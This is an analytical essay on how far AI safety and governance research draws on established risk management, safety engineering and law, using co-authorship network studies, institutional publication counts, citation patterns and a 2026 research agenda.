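A few AI governance researchers had studied established risk management, so the European Commission could appoint people who knew the subject to help lead the drafting of its Code of Practice. But a few people can shape a document even if the rest of their field has changed little. Evidence about the field as a whole comes from co-authorship, citations and research agendas.

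### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate AI safety research is from AI ethics research. They take AI safety to deal mainly with keeping advanced systems under control, and AI ethics with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed. They classified authors in the same way, based on their papers.

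Next they linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. In the resulting network of 4,564 authors, 83.1% of collaborations were within a single field.

Suppose a network has ten links: five between safety researchers, three between ethics researchers, and two between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links (80%) stay within a field, a share network researchers call homophily. Each field looks more open when taken alone. Safety researchers have seven links, five of them to each other (71%), and ethics researchers have five, three of them to each other (60%). The overall figure is higher because the two cross-field links count in both fields' totals but only once in the overall total.

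The real figures follow this pattern, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. For every 100 links between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 within-field links are 83.1% of the total of 591, which matches the published figure. This total has no separate category for links to mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network, so Roytburg and Miller apparently either left those links out or assigned each mixed author to one field. If they left them out, the headline figure excludes links to the people most likely to connect the two fields.

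Even so, the separation is probably real. With two groups of similar size, chance would put only about half of the links within a group. 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other within five co-authorship steps, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random.

The claim that the connection between safety and ethics is fragile has less support. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two fields, but the figure was still 52.9% when the field labels were shuffled. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors and would exist whatever fields they worked in.

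Of the four levels of uptake, co-authorship comes closest to participation. It does not show what researchers read, so a governance researcher who cites Perrow in every paper but never writes with an accident specialist would look completely isolated. Roytburg and Miller chose it because they consider citations a noisy sign of influence, and they accept that it measures social and institutional separation more than a lack of shared ideas.

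The study also covers little of the research that borrows from the older disciplines. It has no category for law or safety engineering, and it excludes journals in those fields as well as preprints, where much of the work on frontier AI governance first appears. The 83.1% figure could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of the gap between AI governance and safety engineering.

### Companies and universities

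Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared institutions rather than fields. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published from January 2020 to March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. They call this subset "AI governance research", although much of it is technical work on alignment and testing.

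The study divided the credit for each paper by authorship. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, the company is credited with half the paper and half its citations. By this count, the universities published more than twice as many generative AI papers as the companies (3,578 against 1,527), but the companies received about 50% more citations. For work on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

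The most influential safety research therefore comes from the companies whose products it studies. It also concentrates on the period before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of a list of high-risk topics in actual use, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. A safety engineer would find this distribution strange, because a safety case is supposed to cover a system until someone retires it.

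One of the listed topics is close to internal audit and assurance. A search of titles and abstracts for terms such as "auditing", "model cards" and "evaluation standards" found the equivalent of 22 papers out of about 5,100, or 0.4%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search would miss papers that used only terms like "safety case" or "risk management".

Strauss and colleagues also found that almost all research on ethics and bias had come to be done at universities, and that companies and universities wrote surprisingly few papers together. The divide that Roytburg and Miller measured may therefore be partly a divide between university and company researchers.

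Counts of this kind can't show whether a paper borrows from another discipline. The paper by Strauss and colleagues, for example, proposes that AI companies give outsiders data on how their deployed systems behave, and compares this to the reports that American banks must file on suspicious transactions. The law protects banks from lawsuits over reports made in good faith, requires confidentiality, and penalises misuse of the information. The paper therefore borrows a specific piece of financial regulation, including its incentives, but a count by institution would record only that its authors work at a social science council, a university and a publisher.

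### Citations in both directions

The references in the 2026 York critique by Feakins and colleagues show the safety engineers' side of the exchange. Of the 85 references, 54 concern AI or autonomous systems, and the other 31 are safety science, meaning works, standards or official documents on safety that do not concern either. At least four of the 54 are by people who work on system safety or assurance.

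Safety engineers who write about frontier AI evidently read a lot of AI research. Some of the paper's 54 citations to AI research are unavoidable, because 13 are its examples of the work it criticises, but without them the count is still 41 to 31 in favour of AI research. In the paper's worked example of a safety argument, the notation and method come from safety engineering, while all twelve sources of evidence are AI documents. The paper cites no law journal articles, although one of its three authors, Phillip Morgan, works at York Law School.

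This is a single list, by people who set out to bring the fields together, so it says little about safety engineers in general.

Some AI reports draw on the older safety literature only at second hand. According to Feakins and colleagues, both the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a 2025 agenda by a large group of AI researchers, rely on Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues to define safety cases. Those two papers cite the Ministry of Defence and a 2016 review of how six British industries use safety cases. A government official who starts from either report would therefore have to follow citations through two steps to reach the work of people who have written safety cases in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

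Second-hand citation is normal, and a long review written for governments has good reasons to cite the AI version of a method, but its readers also get whatever the intermediate paper changed. For example, the International AI Safety Report cites the suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators read risk cases alongside safety cases. A reader who knows the term "risk case" only from that report would not learn the term's history at the Ministry of Defence, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to adopt the proposal.

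### Three research agendas

Dafoe's 2018 agenda did not list law or safety engineering among the useful kinds of expertise. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus divided AI safety research into developing trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them after deployment. It includes safety cases, so at least one tool from the older industries had reached a list of international priorities, though by the indirect route described above.

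Ziosi and colleagues went much further in April 2026. Following the stages of risk management in ISO 31000, they set out 39 open problems, each with a list of people who should work on it. They sort the problems into three kinds:

- Researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus.
- AI practice is out of line with established risk management, or AI poses a challenge to it.
- People agree on what to do, and the methods fit, but they do it badly or not at all.

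| Stage | No consensus | Conflict with established methods | Poor implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Identification | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Evaluation | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Mitigation | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| All stages | 8 | 18 | 12 |

The table leaves out one problem whose kind is unclear. Nearly half of the rest involve a conflict with established methods. Most of the problems that lack a consensus are in analysis, the stage that includes testing models and estimating risks.

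In some of the 18 conflicts, a sound method exists and AI companies do something else. In others, the companies would like to use the method but it doesn't work on AI, so not all 18 are lessons that AI developers have ignored.

The use of "marginal risk" is mostly an example of the first. Many AI companies now assess how much risk a new model adds compared with a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If a company accepts any model that raises risk by no more than 10% over its predecessor, eight successive releases could each add 10% and pass, but together they would multiply the risk by 1.1⁸, or about 2.1. European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but its GAMAB principle (a French acronym) requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the state of the art. That rule allows no increase in risk, so small increases can't accumulate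 in this way.

Hazard and operability studies are closer to the second situation. A team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process, for example in a chemical plant. For a pipe, the team asks what happens if there is no flow, or more pressure than the design allows. These questions assume that the design specifies a correct flow and pressure. A general-purpose model has no comparable specification for most of what it does, and Ziosi and colleagues note that such techniques were originally meant for bounded, predictable systems.

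It is hard to say which situation applies to safety cases. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have left out much of the method. If they are right, AI developers should learn to write better safety cases. Ziosi and colleagues ask under what conditions the method suits frontier AI, citing Leveson's argument that safety cases lose value when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. If that argument applies here, even well-written safety cases could give false comfort, and the effort might be better spent on finding hazards.

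Security engineers, AI researchers and safety engineers can also misunderstand each other because they use the same terms differently. In computer security, threat modelling means looking for threats to a system, but AI companies often use the term for threats that the system poses to everyone else. Feakins and colleagues suggest that what AI researchers call a threat model roughly corresponds to a "hazardous event" in Guide 51.

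Ziosi and colleagues cite ten works on risk management, system safety, reliability and hazard analysis, published between 1971 and 2015, and conclude that the application of these approaches to frontier AI "remains comparatively limited". They name a few exceptions, including the framework by Campos and colleagues that SaferAI later used to score companies. Their general conclusion is an expert judgment rather than a count, but they reviewed the literature stage by stage and have an interest in seeing these methods succeed.

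### Who the 2026 agenda calls on

AI developers are listed among those who should work on 37 of the 39 problems, regulators on 13, and safety engineers or safety engineering researchers on nine. Counting safety engineering as useful expertise is a clear change from Dafoe's 2018 agenda.

Ziosi and colleagues name safety engineers for six of the nine problems about mitigation, but for none of the eleven about analysis. Analysis includes risk modelling, for which nuclear engineers have used fault trees and event trees for decades. One analysis problem calls for risk management experts from other sectors, such as aviation. Still, an engineer who joined only at the mitigation stage would be designing safeguards based on other people's risk models, without having had the chance to question them.

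Legal scholars do not appear on any of the 39 lists. The lists mention regulators as people who will have to act, but none includes the researchers who study why some regulators succeed and others fail. This omission is odd because regulatory theory routinely covers problems such as how to get companies to report incidents without overwhelming the authorities, and how to stop companies from choosing lenient auditors.

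The agenda's scope is part of the explanation. It deals mainly with what happens inside organisations, and lawyers have written their own agendas, such as the one by Winter and colleagues in 2021. To keep the paper manageable, Ziosi and colleagues also left out monitoring, reporting and consultation, which some frameworks call risk governance and which would include the three lines model. The most thorough agenda so far therefore covers little of the borrowing that began first, although Ziosi and colleagues say they may add these topics in a later version.

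### Authors, training and peer review

Feakins and colleagues at York list 13 documents on safety cases for frontier AI and give the institution behind each. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a part in five. The others come from GovAI, Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent researchers, and none comes from a university. This is partly because the team looked for work by AISI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the frontier companies, or work that the International AI Safety Report cited. The team took each institution from the correspondence address or the publisher's website, so the list doesn't show where every author worked or what they had studied.

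The list does show how small the group is. Two of the 13 documents are company policies, and nine of the other eleven list Marie Buhl, Joshua Clymer or Tomek Korbak as an author. In a group this small, a misunderstanding can spread quickly from one paper to the next, but an assurance engineer could also correct it quickly by convincing only a few people.

None of the work on the list had gone through formal peer review, which the York team attribute to the short timeframes in which frontier AI researchers work. Roytburg and Miller counted only conference papers and excluded preprints, partly because preprints are not reviewed, so they would have missed all of this literature.

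Peer review might have caught some of the problems that Feakins and colleagues found, but only if the reviewer was familiar with safety cases, and someone who reviews for a machine learning conference may never have seen one. Roytburg and Miller recommend joint conference tracks with review panels drawn from both safety and ethics, and the same arrangement would suit safety engineering. The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case, whose team included an assurance specialist, was more demanding than most peer review.

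A document may not draw on a specialist's literature even when the specialist is one of its authors. The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists John McDermid, the York safety engineer, among its more than 90 authors, but it took its definition of safety cases from the AI literature. With so many authors, most can have influenced only small parts of the text, so McDermid's inclusion is stronger evidence that he had access to the drafting process than that he influenced the report.

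The 16 organisations listed as affiliations in the 2026 agenda by Ziosi and colleagues fit the same pattern. They include universities, AI governance groups and bodies that work on AI standards. None is identified as a law school or a safety engineering group, although entries such as "Stanford University" and "University of Toronto" don't specify a department. The co-authors' knowledge of the standards seems to come largely from AI governance researchers who learned them, as Schuett and Koessler had learned risk assessment techniques in 2023.

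Doctoral training could change this more than invitations to join author lists would. SAINTS, the University of York's publicly funded doctoral centre for safe AI systems, supported the work of Feakins and colleagues, all three of whom belong to it. Researchers who learn both fields during their doctorates would not need an intermediary to explain what a hazard log is or how a language model is trained.

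The York group came to frontier AI from earlier work on autonomous systems. In 2019, Habli, McDermid and Morgan helped write a paper on assuring the safety of these systems, which combined engineering, ethics and law. Engineers and lawyers at York were already working together on AI when most AI governance researchers had not yet cited either discipline.
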